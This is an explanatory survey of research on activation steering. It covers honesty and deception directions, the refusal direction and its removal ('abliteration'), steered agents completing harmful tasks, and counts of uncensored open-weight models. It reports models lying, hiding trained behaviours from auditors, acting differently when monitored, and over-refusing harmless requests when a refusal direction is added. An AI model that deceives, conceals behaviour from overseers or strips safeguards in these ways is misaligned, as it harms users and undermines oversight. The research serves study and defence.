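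Wang and colleagues' threat-based vector has a related weakness. It comes from comparing prompts with and without a threat, so it may represent the threat, or the model's response to being threatened, as well as lying.

Models can lie much more often when told to than when lying is merely useful. In one setting of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived 9.38% of the time when deception was merely useful and 87.50% of the time when instructed to deceive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro deceived at a similar rate under instruction (85.94%) but far more often than Gemini without it (53.12%). The instructed prompts also gave the models a deceptive role and worked examples, so the gap between conditions reflects more than the instruction alone.

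Glover responded by building the vector without contrasting instructions. The researchers put four models in scenarios with a motive to hide something, let each model decide what to do, and had another model grade the replies. The vector was the difference of means between deceptive and honest replies. Adding it in the honest direction made the models disclose the truth in most cases, even when instructed to conceal it. This shows that a vector can work without a contrast between instructions, but Glover reports results only for steering toward honesty.

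A direction can also pick up the wording of a lie. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built directions from models playing honest and deceptive characters, then tested them on cases where a model denies knowing something. "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. When the true and false denials used the same words, the team's three main directions did not clearly outperform random ones on three of four models, so they had mostly been detecting the wording of a denial.

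Luikham compared vectors from instructed and uninstructed lies by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine was about 0.5 for activations recorded during the model's replies, indicating partial similarity, but close to zero at the point in the text that gave the most effective steering vectors. Yet vectors from either kind of lie could steer the other kind. The objection is therefore partly right about what an instructed vector contains, but the vector can do more than make a model obey.

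### What a clean test requires

An experiment can show that subtracting an honesty vector induces lying only if the model would otherwise tell the truth. The prompt should either ask for honesty or not mention honesty or lying. The researchers must also make sure the model has the right answer, either by asking it without steering, as MASK does, or by putting the fact in the prompt.

The test then has to distinguish a lie from a broken answer. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, found this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. Nyoma took a deception direction that reliably identified lies in this model and added it while the model answered eight factual questions. At first, Nyoma counted any reply without the correct word as a success, and all eight attempts qualified. But the replies included "Snowfall" in place of Everest and "Harmony" in place of Mercury. When Nyoma required a plausible false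 answer, none of the eight did. Subtracting the direction from lying runs also failed to restore the correct answer in any of the eight cases.

Experiments need random vectors of the same size as a control to show that the direction matters. They also need to report yes-or-no questions separately according to whether the correct answer is yes or no. Researchers should also check for side effects. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), a paper on honesty steering, includes questions about arbitrary preferences, such as whether to choose blue or red. If steering changes those answers too, it affects more than honesty. A test of the obedience objection would use a vector derived from lies the model was not told to tell. Comparing steering with simply telling the model to lie would show whether the vector adds anything.

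Part of Luikham's experiment meets most of these conditions. The prompt stated a fact and told the model to answer honestly, while Luikham steered it towards deception with a vector derived from instructed lies. The average fabrication score rose from 0.4 to 78.3 and the omission score from 2.3 to 82.1. With random vectors, fabrication stayed below 1 and omission below 6. The steered replies remained mostly coherent, scoring about 90 out of 100, compared with 95 before steering. Luikham also labelled 120 replies by hand and, on whether a reply was deceptive, agreed with the judge in 85% of cases for fabrication and 82% for omission, though the judge was too lenient about garbled text.

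This is much stronger evidence than either 2025 paper offers that the dishonest sign can override a request for honesty. The obedience objection still partly applies, because every prompt in this part of the experiment, including the honest ones, began with definitions of fabrication and omission. The vector may therefore have made the model act as though it had received the other instruction. A vector derived from uninstructed lies still raised omission to 80.9, but it raised fabrication only to 22.4. The result least dependent on instructions comes from the scenarios with a motive, where a vector of this kind raised fabrication from 6.2 to 45.9.

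Steering also gave no clear advantage over prompting the model to deceive. When Luikham told the model to deceive, the model scored 91.0 for fabrication and 79.9 for omission, about the same as or higher than under steering. Steering matters more when one person controls the weights and another writes the prompts, because the second person's request for honesty may fail.

These results come from a single model that readily lies on request. Most later work has measured only steering toward honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that such steering raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, used it to cut uninstructed deception in a multi-agent game to zero. None of these experiments tested steering toward lying on a model that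 refuses to lie when asked.

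## An honesty direction that still works after fine-tuning

People who download open-weight models often fine-tune them and publish the altered copies. An honesty direction would be much more useful if researchers could extract it once from the original model and use it on all of those copies. Herbster and colleagues, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested this with a direction from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and repeated part of the work on Qwen3.6-27B.

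To find the direction, the team wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each one twice, once instructed to report truthfully and once instructed to deflect. The team then trained a logistic regression classifier to separate the activations behind the two sets of replies, and used its weights as the direction. Zou and colleagues had found that such a direction classified well but barely steered. This one, though, is almost the same as the difference of means on Llama (an average cosine of 0.94) and somewhat less close to it on Qwen (0.80). The classifier also supplies a boundary, the point along the direction where its prediction changes from dishonest to honest.

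### Changing only the tokens that look dishonest

Uniform steering, the ordinary kind, adds the same vector to every token, including tokens whose activations already look honest. Herbster and colleagues' two selective methods first compute each token's projection

ρ = h·v̂

where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. The projection measures how far the activation extends towards honesty. If ρ is at or above the boundary m, the token stays as it is. If ρ is below m, the first method moves it to a fixed target s on the honest side:

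h′ = h + (s − ρ)·v̂

The second method reflects it across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2a(m − ρ)·v̂

With a = 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below, and a larger a sends it further.

Suppose, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, that honest activations average 3 along the direction, dishonest ones average 1, and the boundary is at 2. The table shows where three tokens end up.

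| Projection before steering | Uniform (adds 2) | Target (s = 3) | Mirror (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Uniform steering pushes the token at 3.5 far beyond the honest average, while the selective methods do not move it. The selective methods differ on the borderline token at 1.9, which the target method moves by 1.1 and the mirror method by only 0.2.

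### Honesty gained and ability lost

The team first tested the methods on 112 new scenarios of the same kind, with an instruction to hide the mistake. A judge model scored honesty from 0 to 100 and counted omissions as dishonest. The table also shows results on the MASK honesty benchmark and MMLU exam questions.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty about mistakes | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
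| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The target method raised honesty the most and lowered MMLU accuracy the most. On Llama, the activations for ordinary text lie near or below the honesty boundary, so the method moves many harmless tokens all the way to the target. The mirror method hardly moves tokens near the boundary, and it lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. On Qwen, the target method lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points, so the damage depends on where a model's ordinary text lies relative to the boundary. All three methods raised Qwen's MASK score from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%.

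Uniform steering did slightly better than the mirror method on MASK, so selectivity mainly protects the model's abilities and does not make it more honest. Selectivity also helps in longer conversations. All three methods kept the model honest over five turns of questioning about a concealed failure, but uniform steering made it repeat itself most. None of the methods measurably slowed the model down, unlike Zou and colleagues' best method.

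These results required steering the prompt as well as the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, Llama's honesty scores reached just 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. This explanation fits Glover's objection about obedience, so tests without an order to lie are more informative.

One of these was Among Us, a game in which language-model agents play crewmates and impostors, and the impostors deceive the crewmates to win. Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors towards honesty. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method.

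However, the impostors may also have lost because they played badly. The team dismisses this explanation because the selective methods restore honesty "without measurable capability loss", but the target method had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points. The 80% from the mirror method is better evidence that honesty made the difference.

### The same direction in altered copies

For the other two tests, the researchers took the direction from the original Llama model and applied it to fine-tuned copies.

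The copies in the first test came from AuditBench, a set of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to disclose it when asked. An AI investigator questions each model and tries to identify the behaviour. It succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, 35% to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool, and 83% to 91% with Herbster and colleagues' direction and selective methods.

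This shows that the direction helps bring out hidden behaviour, but not necessarily that it stops lies. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving point out that models trained to say false things often cannot be shown to believe the opposite. They surveyed seven families of such open-weight models and in most found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model that has merely learned to deny a behaviour is not dishonest in the sense used here. Steering might also make models confess to things they do not do, and Herbster and colleagues report no test of whether it makes an unaltered model confess falsely.

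In the second test, the team fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the MASK honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with the original model's honesty direction raised the MASK score to 79.4% using the target method and 74.6% using the mirror method.

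Those scores are within two points of what the same methods achieved on the original model, so this fine-tuning barely weakened the direction's effect. But steering towards honesty did not undo the misalignment, as the steered model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% or 20.8% of the time, depending on the method.

Herbster and colleagues' experiment shows that the old honesty direction still works after fine-tuning. They conclude that emergent misalignment "does not rotate the honesty direction", but to show that, they would need to extract a new direction from the fine-tuned model and compare the two. In Luikham's work, almost unrelated vectors could steer the same kind of lie, so the old direction could still work even if the honesty direction had moved.

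Work on other traits also suggests that directions can survive further training. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, researchers trained models on flawed data that made them sycophantic or prone to making things up, then reversed the change by steering against the vector for that trait. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes a direction tied to the helpful character that chat models adopt. That direction looked very similar before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat model. Neither result concerns honesty, and Herbster and colleagues tested altered copies of only one model, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning an honesty direction can survive.

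### Who gains from a direction that lasts

An honesty direction that still works after fine-tuning would help people who audit open-weight models. Suppose a stranger publishes a fine-tuned copy of Llama and an auditor suspects it conceals something. To extract an honesty direction from the copy, the auditor would need examples of it being honest, but its honesty is in doubt. Using a direction extracted from the trusted original would avoid this problem. Reusing that direction would also save work, because the best layer for steering differs between model families and researchers have to search for it each time.

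The same property would also matter for misuse, although this is an inference because Herbster and colleagues steered only towards honesty. If subtracting the direction also works in fine-tuned copies, a single published vector for a popular model could make many of its copies lie, perhaps including some fine-tuned to be more honest. This is plausible because Luikham steered a similar Llama model towards deception. However, several earlier experiments found that adding a vector worked much better than subtracting it, or the reverse.

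Even if the original direction still works after fine-tuning, a malicious user may gain less from it than an auditor does. Someone who wants a copy of the model to lie can choose which copy to use and extract a new direction from it with a few dozen examples. The original direction would save them some effort, but it may be the only one an auditor can trust.

An opponent could also train a copy to resist the auditor's direction. Ackerman's honesty-tuned model became partly resistant to steering along the vector used in its training, and a similar method might make a dishonest model resist steering towards honesty. The AuditBench models had learned not to confess, but nobody had trained them against this direction.

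### The dispute over how well steering works

These results are much stronger than those of some earlier studies. Wu et al. tested steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two small Gemma 2 models. They scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept while following the user's instruction and reading fluently. Prompting averaged 0.894 and the fine-tuning methods averaged between 0.615 and 0.741. Steering averaged 0.239 with the difference of means and 0.127 with Zou and colleagues' method.

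Those concepts are very different from honesty, but Rowan Wang and co-authors (not the Wang of *When Thinking LLMs Lie*) studied honesty in a November 2025 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Herbster and colleagues report that steering elicited honesty only weakly in that study and that fine-tuning did better. Steering cut dishonesty on MASK by about 15% there, compared with about 60% in Herbster and colleagues' own test.

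Herbster and colleagues reply that the earlier studies used worse examples to compute the direction and did not search carefully enough for the right layer. There is some support for this, since the gain in honesty in their own experiments depended heavily on the layer. They tried every layer, while Wu et al. tried two per model. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) similarly challenged and partly overturned another of Wu et al.'s findings, about sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many separate features. When Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labelled the features more carefully, steering with them came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method.

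The reply does not address prompting, which beat LoRA in Wu et al.'s comparison. When Herbster and colleagues told Llama to be honest about its mistakes, it scored 93, compared with 77 for the best steered score. This comparison is unfair to steering because the steered model had been instructed to lie. A fair test would add a request for honesty to the malicious instruction and compare its effect with the vector's. The paper includes neither this test nor a direct comparison with fine-tuning.

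### Spreading the push across layers

If one layer can be the wrong place to steer, another option is to steer many layers gently. Góral, Winkels and Basart, in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, gave each layer its own honesty vector and set the strength at layer ℓ by a bell curve:

a(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − μ)²/(2σ²))

μ is the layer that gets the strongest push, and σ sets how widely the push spreads. The table shows MASK honesty for three of the paper's seven models.

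| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |

Steering a single layer towards honesty made both of these Qwen models less honest. The researchers had already searched for the best layer and strength, so a careless choice of layer can't fully explain the result. Steering across several layers helped all three models, although a single layer worked better on Mistral. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most from steering across layers, rising from 20.8% to 38.0%.

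The shape of the curve mattered too. On two models, Góral and colleagues compared the bell curve with distributing the same total strength evenly, at random, or over one block of layers, and the bell curve beat all three. It also beat adapters like those Zou and colleagues trained, which counts against the view that fine-tuning is always better.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated because the team tuned its settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores for the whole benchmark. Herbster and colleagues tuned theirs on separate scenarios. The experiments also cover little besides MASK, so they do not show how much spreading the push reduces general ability.

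### Getting censored models to tell the truth

In most of these tests, researchers had induced the dishonesty through instructions, training or the rules of a game. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied models that were already dishonest when released. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refuse to discuss these subjects or make false claims about them, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge.

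The team wrote 90 test questions on 12 such subjects. They used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain, and checked its claims with another model. They then tried several methods on two Qwen3 models, including steering with two kinds of honesty vector. Almost every method helped, but steering was not among the best. The most reliable methods were fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects, showing the model examples of truthful answers first, and having it continue plain text instead of replying in its usual chat format. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after. None of the training data mentioned the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself.

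This looks like another weak result for steering, and Herbster and colleagues' reply could apply to it. Casademunt and colleagues tried only two depths, and the vector they report on came from simple statements that were identical in the honest and dishonest versions except for the instruction. Probes trained on the same statements could still detect many of the censored models' falsehoods. Herbster and colleagues did not try their own direction on these questions.

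It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from honesty. Showing the model earlier exchanges helped even when they were random chat unrelated to truthfulness, and fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and replies helped too, though less than fine-tuning on honest answers. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some methods work by disrupting the model's ability to hide information. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained models on either true or false answers and then used the same 90 questions. Both kinds of training changed the models' answers in the same way.

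Whatever the mechanism, the practical benefit is considerable, because a reader in any country can get an account of Tiananmen Square from a model whose developer trained it not to give one. Only part of this benefit depends on open weights, since two of the three leading methods work through text alone. Casademunt and colleagues used those two on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, and honesty scores rose substantially from below 30%. One of the two, having a model continue plain text, requires control over the model's exact input, which an ordinary chat window does not give.

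The team also tested published copies of the Qwen models from which someone had removed the direction for refusing harmful requests. The team had deliberately chosen questions that the original models sometimes answered, rather than ones they always refused. On questions that the models always refused, the team expects that removing this direction would have easily beaten the other methods and lifted most of the censorship.

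## The refusal direction and the removal of safeguards

Casademunt and colleagues tested copies of Qwen with refusal removed, which builds on a finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that separates its activations on harmful requests from its activations on harmless ones. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones too. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

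A user can make the removal permanent by editing the weights so that the model no longer represents anything along the refusal direction. Hobbyists call this abliteration and have published thousands of abliterated models.

The edit worked better on some models than on others. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied 78% to 84% of the time. The edited Llama 2 models complied only 4% to 23% of the time when they ran with their default safety instructions, but 61% to 80% without them. These instructions offer little protection, since whoever holds the weights can remove them.

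General ability hardly changed. In the largest model of each family, scores on exam questions, science questions and school mathematics moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. TruthfulQA measures accuracy, so the lower scores don't mean that the models had started to lie. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

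### What the finding showed about safety training

Safety training taught these models to decline harmful requests but left them able to carry the requests out. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on harmful examples could undo this training. Removing the refusal direction required no further training, and Arditi and colleagues estimated that it cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

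The direction also helps explain the nonsensical-string attack that Zou and colleagues had tried to defend against. In a small Qwen model, such a string brought activations along the refusal direction close to their values for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. The team tested only one string on one model, but the result suggests that some prompt attacks exploit the same weakness as the edit to the weights.

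Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and used the name "refusal direction" cautiously. They wrote that the direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger", or might not correspond to any concept with a simple name. Later research has qualified the words "single" and "refusal" in their title.

### More than one direction

Some later attempts to remove refusal succeeded only partly. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing the direction eliminated refusal in an OLMo and a Qwen model but only reduced it from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. A partial result could mean that refusal has other sources in the model, or that the researchers estimated the direction poorly.

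There is also evidence that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and co-authors found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) grouped requests by the reason a model declines them and computed directions for 11 kinds, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that assume the model has a body. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 in a Gemma model, and some pairs were almost unrelated.

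Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals. One made the model stress that it isn't human, another made it complain of missing information, and others made it moralise.

Removing directions had less uniform effects. In Gemma, no direction drawn from a single kind of refusal reversed more than 14% of refusals in a mixed set of requests, while a direction drawn from all 11 kinds reversed 81%. The figures were 39% and about 70% in Llama, and 74% and 87% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core, with additions specific to each. They also report that removing the safety direction alone made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates at roughly 30% to 50% for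 incomplete or impossible requests, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on which requests are tested. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about much larger ones.

These corrections make little difference to someone who wants to disable the safeguards, because removing one direction can be enough even if there are many. They matter more to developers, because protecting only one direction does not protect refusal.

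### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model classify a harmless instruction as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal directly, without changing that classification, so a model can refuse an instruction it classifies as harmless.

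*Minionese* notes that a model may still represent a request as harmful under attacks that suppress its refusal. Similarly, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that probes for moral content were perfectly accurate both before and after the refusal direction was removed, in all three models. Removing the direction seems to cut the link between recognising harm and acting on it. Lying models look similar in this respect, since Campbell and colleagues could read the right answer from the early layers of a model that was about to give the wrong one.

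### What changes besides refusal

People who publish abliterated models often present them as the original model without its refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this claim with a task that no model refuses. The models played a research director at an investment fund and bet on whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in the coming week. Two original models, a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3, and their abliterated copies made 21,600 decisions on identical evidence.

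| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets that a stock will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Both abliterated copies were more optimistic, as Fafuła had predicted in a plan registered before the experiment. They did not invest better, and no model beat the market. The finding about words of doubt is weaker because Fafuła finalized the word list only after the run, and a registered prediction about low confidence failed. Stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two model families, so the results do not show that abliteration generally makes models overconfident.

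The experiment compared the original models only with abliterated copies, all from one publisher, so it can't show whether the optimism comes from losing refusal or from any edit of that size. An early run also went wrong because the published Gemma copy came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. Fafuła discarded the run, but an ordinary user would probably not have noticed the problem.

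*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects more broadly, using 18 datasets and five steering methods on small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Removing refusal worsened social behaviour most consistently, with models flattering users more and doing more to prolong conversations. Moral judgement and prejudice got much worse in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in Qwen-2.5-7B. Reasoning barely changed in any of the models, which is a reason to distrust exam scores as evidence that removing refusal has no other effects.

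### Agents that no longer refuse

Most of this research looks at single replies. An agent works through many steps and uses tools, so a model that agrees to a harmful task might still fail to complete it. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (published 1 December 2026), Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues steered models from four open-weight families away from refusal and tested them on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents.

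Steering reduced the models' refusal rates from between 29% and 85% of the tasks to between 0% and 3%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B completed 73% of the harmful tasks after steering, the highest rate the team reports. The models largely kept their general knowledge, accuracy with tools and knowledge of hazardous procedures. In three of the four families, they also kept their resistance to prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads during a task contains instructions meant to redirect it. Such an agent would follow its owner's harmful orders but still be hard for others to hijack.

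Refusal rates also varied among the unaltered models. One family refused only 29% of harmful tasks, so its safeguard was weak even before anyone altered its activations.

### Which safety training survives

If refusal is easy to remove because training concentrates it in one place, training that spreads safety more widely should be harder to undo. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that differed in how their developers had prepared the training text. Some were trained only on text that a filter rated safe. For others, the developers had also rewritten harmful passages as educational ones, labeled harmful content, or included examples of refusals.

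The version trained with rewritten harmful passages, but without labels or refusals, refused most often before abliteration but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Versions that combined rewriting with labels or with refusals lost fewer, and the version with every measure lost the fewest. A high refusal rate at release is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will refuse after someone edits it.

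The test was small, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts per model, and it used only one form of the edit. Among the larger models, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals and Qwen3 lost none. But in a quick check of six sensitive prompts, Fafuła found that an abliterated Qwen3 refused at most one. Qwen3 may have withstood one form of the edit but not another, and the same could be true of the SmolLM2 versions that held up better. Safeguards meant to stop a determined opponent generally face this problem, because the opponent can try another method.

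### From honesty directions to refusal directions

A direction is a vector, which is distinct from the method for finding and subtracting it. Arguing that honesty research endangers these safeguards because it teaches people that method would confuse the two.

Honesty and refusal directions come from different examples and have different effects. Someone who subtracts a published honesty vector may get a model that lies, but that does not give them a way to make it answer requests it would refuse.

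Anyone who can compute a refusal direction can use the same method with different examples to compute an honesty direction, or directions for many other traits. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that deception, hallucination and power-seeking are among the easiest traits to steer, and warns that attackers could use steering to undo a model's alignment with few resources. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) acknowledges that reversing the sign of a direction that improves safety may reduce safety, and recommends safeguards that process the model's output after it is generated. Users of an open-weight model can switch those safeguards off.

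Honesty research contributed to the method for removing refusals. Arditi and colleagues name Zou and colleagues' paper among the work on steering that inspired theirs. But Arditi and colleagues published their code, and anyone who wants a model without refusals can now start from that research or download a model that has already been modified. A new paper on honesty adds almost nothing to what such a person can already do. The argument that honesty research helps people remove safeguards was stronger in 2023, before anyone had published the refusal result.

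### Whether steering one trait disturbs another

The separation between the honesty and refusal directions would matter less if an honesty vector weakened refusal by itself. It might, since Zou and colleagues' happiness vector made a Llama 2 model comply with every harmful instruction in their set.

In the closest test, described in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a direction for false answers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and steered against it. AdvBench and StrongReject are two sets of harmful requests.

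| Steering towards true answers | Correct on TruthfulQA | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Mild | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Stronger | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Strongest | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Accuracy and compliance with harmful requests rose together. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusals, so suppressing false answers also suppresses refusals. When they disabled 20 of these heads, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply.

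Arditi and colleagues, however, found that removing refusal slightly lowered scores on the same benchmark, whereas it should make a model more accurate if the two traits were simply opposite ends of one scale. The comparison also lacks a random vector of equal size as a control, so some of the compliance may come from the size of the intervention rather than its direction. In addition, the direction concerns accuracy rather than honesty.

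In *SteeringSafety*, reducing hallucination usually had few side effects. The exceptions came from steering Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text they had been given. Both models' scores for bias and political opinions changed a lot, with Gemma moving to the left and Llama to the right. Llama also lost some of its refusal behaviour and became worse at moral judgement. Siu and colleagues suggest that models represent many concepts in overlapping directions, but say their experiments can't confirm this.

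Overlap with the refusal direction explains a good part of the pattern. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models. With simple attack prompts, some vectors raised harmful compliance by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. Without such prompts, the shifts were usually below 15 points. The trait's name did not reliably predict the effect, since steering towards hostility to LGBTQ people made models refuse more. In five of the six models, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in effect, though in the smallest it accounted for almost none. Removing the refusal component from a vector consistently reduced its effect on safety, which is better evidence than the correlation that the overlap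 causes the effect.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) reports that steering in a random direction can raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, and that vectors for innocent concepts are about as harmful. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to any given one, so overlap with a refusal direction is unlikely to explain the effect of random vectors. Probably some vectors act against refusal directly, and a strong push in any direction sometimes disrupts it.

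Counting refusals can exaggerate the second effect. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. The paper interprets this as general disruption. A model that writes nonsense is counted as not refusing, even though its output helps no one.

Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can use the refusal direction, which works better than the side effects of other steering vectors. Those side effects are a risk for people who steer for good reasons and don't check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors meant only to make Llama and Gemma models more compliant or better at formatting also weakened refusal, and that attacks on the steered models succeeded up to 99% of the time. An auditor who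 steers a model towards honesty could likewise end up with one that answers dangerous questions.

The overlap between honesty and refusal directions also makes the evidence on honesty harder to interpret. *PRISM* (2026) examined a vector labelled "faking", meant to capture a model's tendency to behave differently when it thinks it is being monitored. Adding the vector raised a Llama model's compliance in unmonitored conversations from 41.6% to 71.8%, but a control vector computed only from refusals changed compliance at least as much. An honesty vector that gets a censored model to talk about Tiananmen Square may similarly work by suppressing refusal. To find out, researchers would have to compare it with a refusal vector on the same questions and also test the honesty-steered model on harmful requests.

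## The supply of models with refusals removed

Someone who wants a model without refusals rarely has to edit one, because other people have already published thousands. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, traces these models from their makers to the applications that run on them. The study calls a model "uncensored" if someone has deliberately removed its safeguards, whether by removing the refusal direction, fine-tuning the model, or merging it with one that no longer refuses.

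### How 10a Labs counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, that publishers use to describe models with refusals removed. It also went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. It found 17,727 repositories (pages that hold a model's or dataset's files), which GPT-5 sorted into categories. The results cover January 2024 to early March 2026.

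| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False matches | 5,367 |

A compressed copy stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. It keeps any changes made to the original, including the removal of refusals. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies.

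These numbers are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often they were wrong. Several repositories can also hold the same weights, so the 12,360 relevant repositories may contain fewer distinct models. 10a Labs cites two earlier counts of uncensored models, 8,608 and about 11,000. Sokhansanj, who made the first count, also tested models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a model that its publisher calls uncensored may still refuse a fair number.

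### Many producers, few repackagers

At least 1,055 accounts produced original uncensored models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The largest takes public requests and runs a partly automated process. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the uncensored ones are incidental. Only 24% of producers also repackage, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate.

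Production of models with refusals removed rose after November 2025, when a new tool automated the removal. Producers published about 89 original models a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers, previously about 640, also grew.

The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves around 150 a month with no sign of it, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those producers may have used the tool without mentioning it. Growth may also have begun before the tool appeared, which the earlier average would not show.

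### Why a takedown does not withdraw a model

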